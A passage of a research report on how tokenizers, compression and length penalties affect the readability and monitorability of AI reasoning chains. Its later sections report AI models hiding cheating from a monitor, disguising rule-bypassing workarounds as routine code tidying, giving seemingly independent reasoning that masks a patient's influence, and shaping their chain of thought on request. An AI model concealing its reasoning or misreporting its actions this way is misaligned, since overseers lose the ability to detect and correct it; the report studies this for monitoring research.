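All the tests were in maths. Phrases such as "let's check" are common in other subjects too, but the researchers haven't tested whether the saving carries over to coding or long agentic tasks.

### What the filter gave up

With the filter, 1,000 merges compressed the collected reasoning by about 10%, whereas they would have compressed it by about 28% without it. Many of the sequences the filter rejected were fragments such as "of the", "in the" and "is a", which are extremely common but don't mark a step in the reasoning.

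The filter made the supertokens easier to interpret as labels, but it didn't make the text any more readable, because the text would have contained the same words with or without a vocabulary entry for "of the".

The models might not have achieved the larger saving anyway. When Zhao and colleagues trained QwQ-32B with 1,000 unfiltered merges, early versions wrote 25% more tokens and average accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. The researchers attribute this to merges such as a space joined to a zero. The model could write the same characters as one token or two, and it split its probability between the two options without clearly favoring either.

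A lighter filter, which removed only entries with no letters, left 561 supertokens. These cut QwQ's output by 8.5%, versus 7.5% for the original 250 in the same comparison, but average accuracy was 0.8 points lower.

### Phrases in the vocabulary from the start

A developer training a new model can include phrases in its vocabulary from the beginning. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) builds the vocabulary in two stages. The first is ordinary byte-pair encoding. In the second, merges can also cross spaces, so "by the way" can become a single token. If merges can cross spaces from the start, many entries join the end of one word to the beginning of the next, and the vocabulary is less efficient.

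The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with an ordinary byte-pair encoding tokenizer and seven with SuperBPE. When both had vocabularies of 200,000 entries, the ordinary tokenizer averaged 4.45 bytes per token on a large sample of text and SuperBPE averaged 6.63, so SuperBPE needed 33% fewer tokens. As its vocabulary grows, ordinary byte-pair encoding levels off because it runs out of useful words to add. Even with an entry for every word in the sample, it could not exceed 4.68 bytes per token, the average length of a word.

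Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same amount of computation but different tokenizers. The SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% across 30 tests, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary one, and needed 27% less computation to process the same text. Most of the gain in score came from multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models scored 6.7% and 6.4%, so they were too weak to show how phrase tokens affect long reasoning.

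A related tokenizer, BoundlessBPE, joins only complete words, according to Zhao and colleagues. Both tokenizers learn from general text, while the supertokens in *Shorthand for Thought* come from one model's reasoning.

### Why larger vocabularies help

Adding ordinary words to the vocabulary shortens common phrases much less. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained small models that differed only in vocabulary size, from about 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. In the smallest vocabulary, more than 95% of the 2,500 most frequent words were already single tokens. These words make up about three quarters of ordinary text, so most words in a chain of thought take no fewer tokens with a much larger vocabulary.

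The larger vocabularies still improved the models' predictions slightly, lowering average surprisal from 4.59 bits to 4.52. Nearly all of the gain came from the 2,500 frequent words. For the 20,000 rarest words, average surprisal rose from 16.1 bits to 19.3, so the models typically gave those words about a ninth as much probability as before. Chung and Kim argue that the frequent words outweigh the rare ones because they make up most of the text in both training and tests.

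These models had at most 450 million parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary, and produced no reasoning text. If the pattern holds in reasoning models, a larger vocabulary should make rare words harder for a model to use well, so this result gives no reason to expect more unusual wording.

### Vocabularies that grow as the model writes

Every vocabulary described so far is fixed before the model starts writing. *zip2zip* (2025) presents a way to add entries during a response, using a compression method from 1984 called Lempel-Ziv-Welch. The software reads the text from left to right and makes a new entry each time it meets a new combination. Suppose the tokens are A B A B C B A C:

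- After the first A and B, the list of entries includes AB.
- After the B and the next A, it includes BA.
- The next two tokens are A and B, so the single entry AB replaces them.
- C is next and stays as it is.
- BA replaces the following B and A, and the last C stays.

The eight tokens become six: A, B, AB, C, BA, C. A small network computes each new entry's list of numbers from those of its parts, so the model can read and write the entry immediately. The method reduced input and output tokens by 15% to 40%.

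Compression also damaged arithmetic. The GSM8K score of Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, fell from 82% to 15%. The extra training caused some of that loss, since the same training without compression lowered the score to 40%. The compressed model sometimes wrote malformed or repeated numbers.

*zip2zip++* (Geng, Gentilini and colleagues, 2026) recovered much of the loss. The table compares three versions of Phi-3.5-mini, all with the same extra training.

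| Test | No compression | Original method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75% | 36% | 68% |
| MATH-500 | 36% | 15% | 24% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58% | 26% | 32% |

Most of the improvement on GSM8K came from a rule that digits never merge with anything, which alone raised accuracy from 36% to 61%. Zhao and colleagues' filter also excludes merges of several digits. Merging a phrase such as "the problem says" into one token is safer than merging the digits of a number such as "4086".

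The text a person reads is again ordinary language, but decoding it is more complicated. An entry that stands for AB in one response may stand for something else in the next, so the software must rebuild the list of entries as it decodes. If the model writes A and B separately when AB was available, the original decoder's list no longer matches the model's, and the decoder can misread everything that follows. Geng and colleagues changed the decoder to recognize a missed merge and continue decoding. Anyone with the decoder and the full sequence of tokens can therefore recover the words, though a fragment from the middle may not be enough.

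### Models that read and write bytes

Byte-level models can spell any text with 256 possible bytes instead of a vocabulary of words or phrases. Their output is readable once software joins the bytes together. But gpt-oss's tokens average 4.25 bytes each, so a model that processed the same reasoning one byte at a time would run more than four times as often.

Geng and colleagues explain that recent byte-level models avoid this by learning to group bytes into longer patches. One of them, the Byte Latent Transformer, sets the patch boundaries based on how predictable the next byte is. A predictable phrase can then pass through most of the model in fewer steps without having a fixed vocabulary entry.

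The effect of a length penalty would depend on the unit it counted. Under most tokenizers, a model saves no tokens by writing "Dg" for "Dog", but a penalty on bytes would reward it for dropping vowels. A penalty on patches would favour predictable wording if predictable text forms longer patches.

### Codes without a spelling

Some researchers have replaced written reasoning with learned codes that have no text equivalent. Token Assorted replaces the first steps of a chain of thought with codes and leaves the later steps in words. The codes come from a separate network that has learned to represent pieces of reasoning with a limited set of symbols. Coconut goes further and feeds some of the model's internal numbers back into it without choosing a token. Zhao and colleagues write that both methods compress reasoning strongly but lose interpretability.

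The 64 meaningless tokens that Ramji and colleagues added to Qwen3-8B are another learned code. In their illustration, a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. A model that reasons in words writes d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4 and solves for the distance, d. Their model writes 13 tokens with labels such as C, AE, F and BB, then gives the answer, 120 km. The labels are arbitrary, and no table links "AE" to a step in the calculation.

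The code holds information. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled its tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the 82.4% the model scored before any of this training. The order of the tokens therefore matters, as it does with words. The token frequencies also came to resemble word frequencies in a human language, with a few tokens used constantly and many used rarely.

On harder problems, the model seems to have gone back to reasoning in words. It could write at most 128 code tokens, but it averaged 3,438 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, so at least 3,310 of those were in its ordinary response. It scored 24.4%, while the version that reasoned in words scored 25.6% with 9,343 tokens. A reader could still follow much of the working in the response. The results don't show that a short code can replace long reasoning.

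The table shows how a reader could recover words from each kind of vocabulary.

| Vocabulary | What one unit stands for | How to recover the words |
|---|---|---|
| Supertokens, SuperBPE | A fixed string of letters | Look it up |
| zip2zip | A string from earlier in the text | Rebuild the list of entries from the start |
| Bytes | One byte | Join them together |
| Token Assorted | A learned code for a piece of reasoning | No exact spelling to look up |
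| Ramji and colleagues' tokens | Whatever training made useful | No known method |
| Coconut | A list of internal numbers | No known method |

For monitoring, the important difference is whether the entries have a fixed spelling, as in the first three rows, or are learned codes, as in the last three. This has little to do with how many tokens each method saves. Anyone with the right software can decode an entry with a fixed spelling and get the same words. Finding out what a learned code means takes research, and the answer could change if the developer retrained the model. Ramji and colleagues suggest that people could analyse their tokens to help with monitoring, since the tokens are at least separate units that researchers can count and compare, but they don't report testing whether a monitor could do this.

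However, a supertoken's meaning can change even though its spelling is fixed. A model could learn to use the supertoken "Wait, hold on" as a pause, even when it has found nothing to reconsider. Training also adjusts the supertoken separately from "Wait", "hold" and "on", so the phrase might affect the model differently as one token than as several, even though it looks the same to a reader. Researchers could check this by rewriting the supertokens in a response as ordinary tokens and seeing whether the model still reached the same answer.

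### A length penalty on a larger vocabulary

None of these studies extends a vocabulary, trains the model with a length penalty and then measures how legible its reasoning is. Ramji and colleagues come closest, since they combined new tokens with reinforcement learning and a hard limit of 128 tokens. But their reward did not favour shorter sequences within that limit, and the new tokens had no text to read. Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, with no reward for brevity. They describe the result as readable because it decodes to ordinary text, but they did not test it on readers.

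Supertokens would change what a length penalty rewards. With an entry for ", the problem says", the full phrase takes one token. If the model drops "the", no entry matches and ", problem says" takes three, so the penalty would now favor keeping the article instead of dropping it. Supertokens would have little effect on the incentive to make larger cuts. If they shortened a 431-token check by 8%, it would still take about 396 tokens, and a model would save nearly as much as before by leaving it out.

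The missing experiment would start with Zhao and colleagues' two versions of the same model, trained on the same examples with and without supertokens. Researchers would train both with the same length penalty until they were equally accurate, then compare the decoded text. They would need to count words as well as tokens, because the version with supertokens could use fewer tokens while writing more words.

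## Could tokenizer design help to keep reasoning readable?

A new tokenizer can change which wording a length penalty favours only if it changes the relative token counts of different wordings. If it lengthens all text by the same factor, it either has no effect on the penalty or has an effect the developer could have achieved by changing a setting.

### When every rollout grows by the same factor

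Suppose a new tokenizer uses 1.3 times as many tokens for any text. The three correct rollouts from the earlier examples, of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, now take 1,300, 1,950 and 2,600, although their words are the same. Arora and Zanette's penalty depends on z, a rollout's distance from the mean length in standard deviations. If every length grows by a factor of k:

z = (k × length − k × mean) / (k × standard deviation) = (length − mean) / standard deviation

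The k cancels, so the rewards don't change, but penalties that include a fixed number of tokens become harsher. The table gives the rewards for the three rollouts, from shortest to longest.

| Penalty | Setting | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | α = 0.4 | 0.91, 0.80, 0.69 | 0.91, 0.80, 0.69 |
| Fixed price | 0.0001 per token | 0.900, 0.850, 0.800 | 0.870, 0.805, 0.740 |
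| Hard limit | 1,800 tokens | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Target length | 1,250 tokens, λ = 0.5 | 1, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.98, 0.72, 0.46 |

The target is the harshest in the long run, because λ keeps rising until the average rollout fits into 1,250 new tokens, which hold only as much text as 962 old ones. The lazy penalty of Yuan and colleagues falls in between, because it compares rollouts with one another but also exempts a fixed 200 tokens, which would now hold only as much text as about 154 old ones.

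A developer can undo all of this by dividing the penalty per token by 1.3 and multiplying the limits and targets by 1.3. If nobody remembered to, the old limit would unintentionally put more pressure on the model's wording. The same mistake can help readers when the new tokenizer fits more text into each token. At the average rates that Liu and colleagues measured on general text, a limit of 2,000 tokens holds about 8,900 bytes with an ordinary tokenizer and 13,260 with SuperBPE, which has entries for phrases.

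### Making the readable version cheaper

Suppose a model can write the same reasoning as a readable chain of 1,000 tokens or a terse one of 800. A new vocabulary has entries for common phrases, which shorten the readable chain by 15% but don't shorten the terse one, because it has already dropped those phrases. The readable chain now takes 850 tokens, and the gap shrinks from 200 tokens to 50.

The terse chain is still shorter, but a small difference in accuracy can now outweigh the difference in length. Say that the readable style gives the right answer 90% of the time and the terse style 89%, and that every token costs 0.0001. The average rewards are:

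| Vocabulary | Readable | Terse |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.90 − 0.100 = 0.800 | 0.89 − 0.080 = 0.810 |
| With phrase tokens | 0.90 − 0.085 = 0.815 | 0.89 − 0.080 = 0.810 |

Training favours the terse style with the old vocabulary and the readable one with the new.

Under Arora and Zanette's penalty, the phrase tokens might not help. Suppose half the correct rollouts are readable, half are terse, and nothing else affects their length. Then z is +1 for the readable rollouts and −1 for the terse ones, and their rewards are 0.71 and 0.89, whether the gap in length is 200 tokens or 50. Narrowing the gap helps only if lengths vary mostly for other reasons, such as the number of checks. With a standard deviation of about 400 tokens, narrowing it from 200 tokens to 50 would reduce the difference in reward from about 0.05 to about 0.01.

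The 15% figure is also generous. The supertokens that Zhao and colleagues tested saved 8.1% on average, and phrase tokens would also shorten terse reasoning, which contains some stock phrases. If they shortened the terse chain by 10%, they would have to shorten the readable one by 28% to make the two equally long.

The choice of phrases matters as much as their number. A vocabulary removes the incentive to drop small words only if it has entries for the phrases that contain them. With an ordinary tokenizer, "sum of the digits" takes four tokens and "sum of digits" takes three. With an entry for "of the", both take three, so dropping "the" saves no tokens. Zhao and colleagues filtered out "of the", so a vocabulary designed for readable grammar would be quite different from theirs.

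Adding phrases to a tokenizer's vocabulary would do little to prevent missing steps. If models save most of their tokens by deleting whole checks, as in the solutions that Hou and colleagues published, the tokenizer can influence only a small part of what a length penalty removes.

### What it costs to change a tokenizer

A developer has to choose the vocabulary before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. During that stage, the model learns a list of numbers for each vocabulary entry. A developer who swaps the tokenizer afterwards has to teach the model new lists.

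Larger vocabularies also add parameters to a model. If each entry has 8,192 parameters in an input table and as many in an output table, 100,000 phrase entries add 1.6 billion. That is very little in a model with several hundred billion parameters, but a model with 4 billion would grow by about 13% even if each entry had only 2,560 parameters in each table. Models may also learn rare entries poorly, since the small models that Chung and Kim trained became worse at predicting rare words as their vocabularies grew.

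Developers also define context windows and length limits in tokens, set prices per token, and tie any second model that scores text during training to a particular vocabulary.

The most serious obstacle may be the compute needed to test a new tokenizer. A length penalty is applied near the end of training, so comparing two vocabularies fairly requires pretraining two models and putting both through reinforcement learning. Adding entries to a finished model's vocabulary takes much less compute, and Zhao and colleagues had to adjust only the new entries and four layers. But when they added 1,000 unfiltered phrases this way, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell sharply, and a vocabulary with entries like "of the" would be closer to that unfiltered list.

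Developers would also have to weigh readability against accuracy, speed and coverage of languages, the usual reasons for choosing a tokenizer. Anthropic accepted higher token counts for English prose in Claude Opus 4.7 because it thought the new tokenizer made the model better.

### Tokens, characters or surprisal

A developer can change how heavily one wording is penalized relative to another without changing the tokenizer, by having the length penalty count something other than tokens. The table compares five ways to write one step. Its token counts are based on one token for every number and every common word in either language, and two for an invented abbreviation. The surprisal figures are made-up values for a reference model that has just read ordinary English reasoning.

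| Wording | Tokens | Characters | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining balance is 36 | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Remaining balance 36 | 3 | 20 | 16 |
| Rmng blnc 36 | 5 | 12 | 30 |
| 余额是36 ("The balance is 36") | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Harbour 36 | 2 | 10 | 24 |

A penalty on tokens rewards dropping "the" and "is" but not dropping vowels. A penalty on characters rewards both and favours Chinese most. Counting bytes instead would reduce that advantage, since the Chinese version takes 11 bytes. The private code word gets a low penalty whether tokens or characters are counted. The full English sentence gets the lowest penalty only when the penalty is based on surprisal.

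Measuring length in characters treats models with different tokenizers alike, which is useful for comparing finished models and for billing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical questions, after deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score dropped by about 3.5 points. This deduction applies to scoring final answers, not to training. If it were used to penalize long reasoning during training, it would reward a model for dropping letters from words, such as writing "rmng blnc" for "remaining balance".

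Tokenizer design has almost no effect on wording when the penalty is based on surprisal. The surprisal of a string is the sum over its tokens, and a good reference model can easily predict the later pieces of a word. If "overshadows" has a surprisal of 12 bits as one token, its pieces might have 11, 0.8 and 0.2 bits when it is split into three. The split would triple a flat per-token penalty on the word but hardly change a surprisal penalty.

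This works only if the reference model and the trained model split text into tokens in the same way. Massoli and colleagues, who used reference models from the Qwen family, warn that a reference model with a different tokenizer could penalize the trained model's ordinary formatting instead of its wordiness. If the reference model is too weak, its predictions approach a uniform guess, and the penalty becomes a count of tokens again.

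The method takes little compute compared with introducing a new tokenizer. Using a 7-billion-parameter reference model slowed the generation of training rollouts by less than 6%, and the reference model isn't needed after training. On GPQA's science questions, a model trained this way was 6.6 points more accurate and wrote 24% less than one trained with a flat penalty.

One published example suggests what reasoning looks like after training with a surprisal penalty. The problem is to find the sine of one angle of a right-angled triangle, given the sine of another. The original model restated the code for the drawing, worked out the sides and reconsidered its work several times. The model trained with the penalty used 154 tokens and began, "First, observe that triangle RST is a right-angled triangle at point S." Its solution kept articles and verbs and used a shorter method.

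Penalizing surprisal has weaknesses as a guard on readability, though. Predictable words still incur a small penalty, and the stretches of very predictable text in the original reasoning mostly disappeared after training. Repetition is also penalized too lightly to prevent loops. Once a phrase has appeared three times in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to a fourth, so a loop like o3's 14 repetitions of one phrase would add little penalty after the first few rounds. A private code word would likewise be penalized heavily at its first appearance and less at each later one.

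The more worrying weakness of a surprisal penalty is that it may most strongly discourage the unusual statements that a monitor especially needs to see. The reference model reads the reasoning but not the question, so anything specific to the question incurs a high penalty when it first appears. A five-digit number has a surprisal of about 16.6 bits if all digits are equally likely, and a remark such as "the professor prefers D" is also hard to predict in the middle of a calculation. Massoli and colleagues tested accuracy and length, and a hint test on their models would show whether the penalty suppresses such remarks.

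A developer could also set the length penalty for each token by hand, for example by exempting "the" and "therefore". But a model can use extra tokens to do more computation, as the filler experiments showed, so exempting words would encourage it to pad its reasoning with them.

These alternatives all change how heavily training penalizes readable text, but not how much computation it takes to generate common phrases like "of the". Phrase tokens are the only option here that reduces that computation, which is the best argument for them. A developer whose readable reasoning chains take 15% less computation has less reason to apply a strong length penalty.

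### Training for a reader

Developers can also reward readable text directly or give the model readable examples to imitate before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did both for R1, training it on readable examples and then rewarding it for keeping to one language. Training on examples has had mixed results, since o3's safety training included them and seems to have produced the long repetitions. The source of the examples may also matter. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. That is a drawback for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor.

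A more ambitious approach rewards reasoning that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. This is further evidence that reasoning can become illegible without a length penalty.

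Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover tries to convince the verifier, using correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then trains on a mixture that includes the new attempts to fool it, and another round begins.

The reward in the helpful role starts from the verifier's score for a solution, relative to the average for that problem. In this example with invented scores, the prover has written four solutions:

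| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.0 | −1 |

The prover gets no more reward for a correct solution that the small model can't follow than for a completely wrong one, so training strongly favors clear solutions.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than before. It still solved fewer than the version trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They were surprised that text written for a small model also suited people.

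The method depends on the gap in training compute between the two models. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues also needed problems with known answers.

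The main limitation for monitoring is that the verifier checks whether a solution is right, not whether the model used it to get its answer. A model that took its answer from a professor's remark and then wrote clean algebra leading to it would do very well in this game if the answer were correct. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy from legibility training by separating the chain of thought from a proof written for the reader. That might work, but it would leave the chain of thought itself without any training for legibility.

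Anwar and colleagues use a training objective closer to what a monitor needs, rewarding a chain of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict. Suppose a model writes four chains for one question, and the first leads to the answer D. If D has a probability of 0.8 after that chain and 0.5 on average across all four, the reward for the first chain is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. A model could also get this reward by using a code in which some odd word means "I will answer D". To discourage this, a second term penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain.

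They tested this as a repair after compression. A length penalty first lowered the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B for coverage and legibility on GPQA from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, according to a language model that acted as judge. Their training then recovered part of the loss on three sets of questions:

| Test | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
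| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Another experiment used a small coding model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. The monitor's catch rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Rewarding the model only for writing more produced reasoning of almost the same length, but the catch rate was just 3.9%. Longer reasoning did little to help the monitor unless it also revealed more about what the model would do.

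This kind of repair is an alternative to a new tokenizer. It works on a model that is already trained, can restore missing content as well as wording, and keeps most of the savings. But like any training on the reasoning itself, it can make a chain of thought look informative for the wrong reasons.

### Reasoning that stays out of the text

A tokenizer can affect only what a model writes down. Recurrent depth, reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra, lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, passes data through some of its layers several times per token instead of once. Sixty layers used twice can do as many consecutive steps as 120 layers used once, with half as many layers to store.

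The report rests on an anonymous source at *The Information*, and Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny it. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used the technique in part of the model. According to Kahn, several of the experts who objected were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the method and extending it until no readable reasoning was left. Pachocki replied that monitoring may well get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

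Redwood Research has proposed a way to measure how many consecutive steps of computation a model can do between one readable token and the next. For an ordinary transformer, it is roughly:

depth = layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

Here d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, d = 8,192 and n = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Running all the layers twice would double it to 10,320. A tokenizer that shortened the text by a third would lower the logarithm of n by at most one and the depth by at most 60, so a better vocabulary can't make up for the 5,160 that even one extra loop through the layers adds.

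Redwood Research counts a token as readable only if the model learned its meaning from human text in pretraining or the token has a clear meaning of its own. Phrases that are in the vocabulary from the start would meet this standard, but the meaningless tokens used by Ramji and colleagues do not. The measure doesn't account for later changes in wording, so text still counts as readable even if a heavy length penalty has made it illegible.

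OpenAI found that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote longer chains of the same length. Astra could also do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it could manage this way, measured by how long a human would take, may have grown about tenfold.

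In some tests, Astra was harder to monitor than the older model even when their chains were equally long. In one of them, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave a plausible medical case that seemed independent of the patient. Another test used coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, and the gap appeared among shorter chains. Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while the older model more often wrote that it was bypassing the rules. All of this reasoning was in fluent English, so a vocabulary that encoded fluent English in fewer tokens would not have made the influence or the cheating easier to detect.

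Astra can also control its chain of thought far better than earlier models. When OpenAI gave models a rule for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed it in 60.9% of chains of about 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of its chains, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. When told to alternate capital and small letters, it wrote a whole calculation that way, although such spelling breaks words into fragments and should use many more tokens than normal text.

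The causes are disputed. OpenAI is quite confident that the new architecture did not cause the improvement in models' control over their reasoning. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with the architecture being a significant cause of the fall in monitorability. Both could be right, because controlling reasoning and reasoning without writing it down are different abilities, although OpenAI found that they tend to improve together. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the models that followed in November.

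OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. If a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, that reasoning still has to appear, and its wording still matters. The number of such tasks depends partly on how good the underlying model is. Pachocki found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining (those that predict text better) can do more without written reasoning. draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, using evidence from several developers, that the link is strong.

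This could complicate tokenizer design. Developers mostly change tokenizers to get better models, and both Chung and Kim's larger vocabularies and SuperBPE's phrase tokens brought some improvement. A vocabulary that let a model write readable reasoning in fewer tokens might also make it slightly better at solving problems without reasoning first. No one has measured this effect, and it may be tiny. An experiment on tokenizers and readability would need to test the models with their reasoning switched off as well as on.
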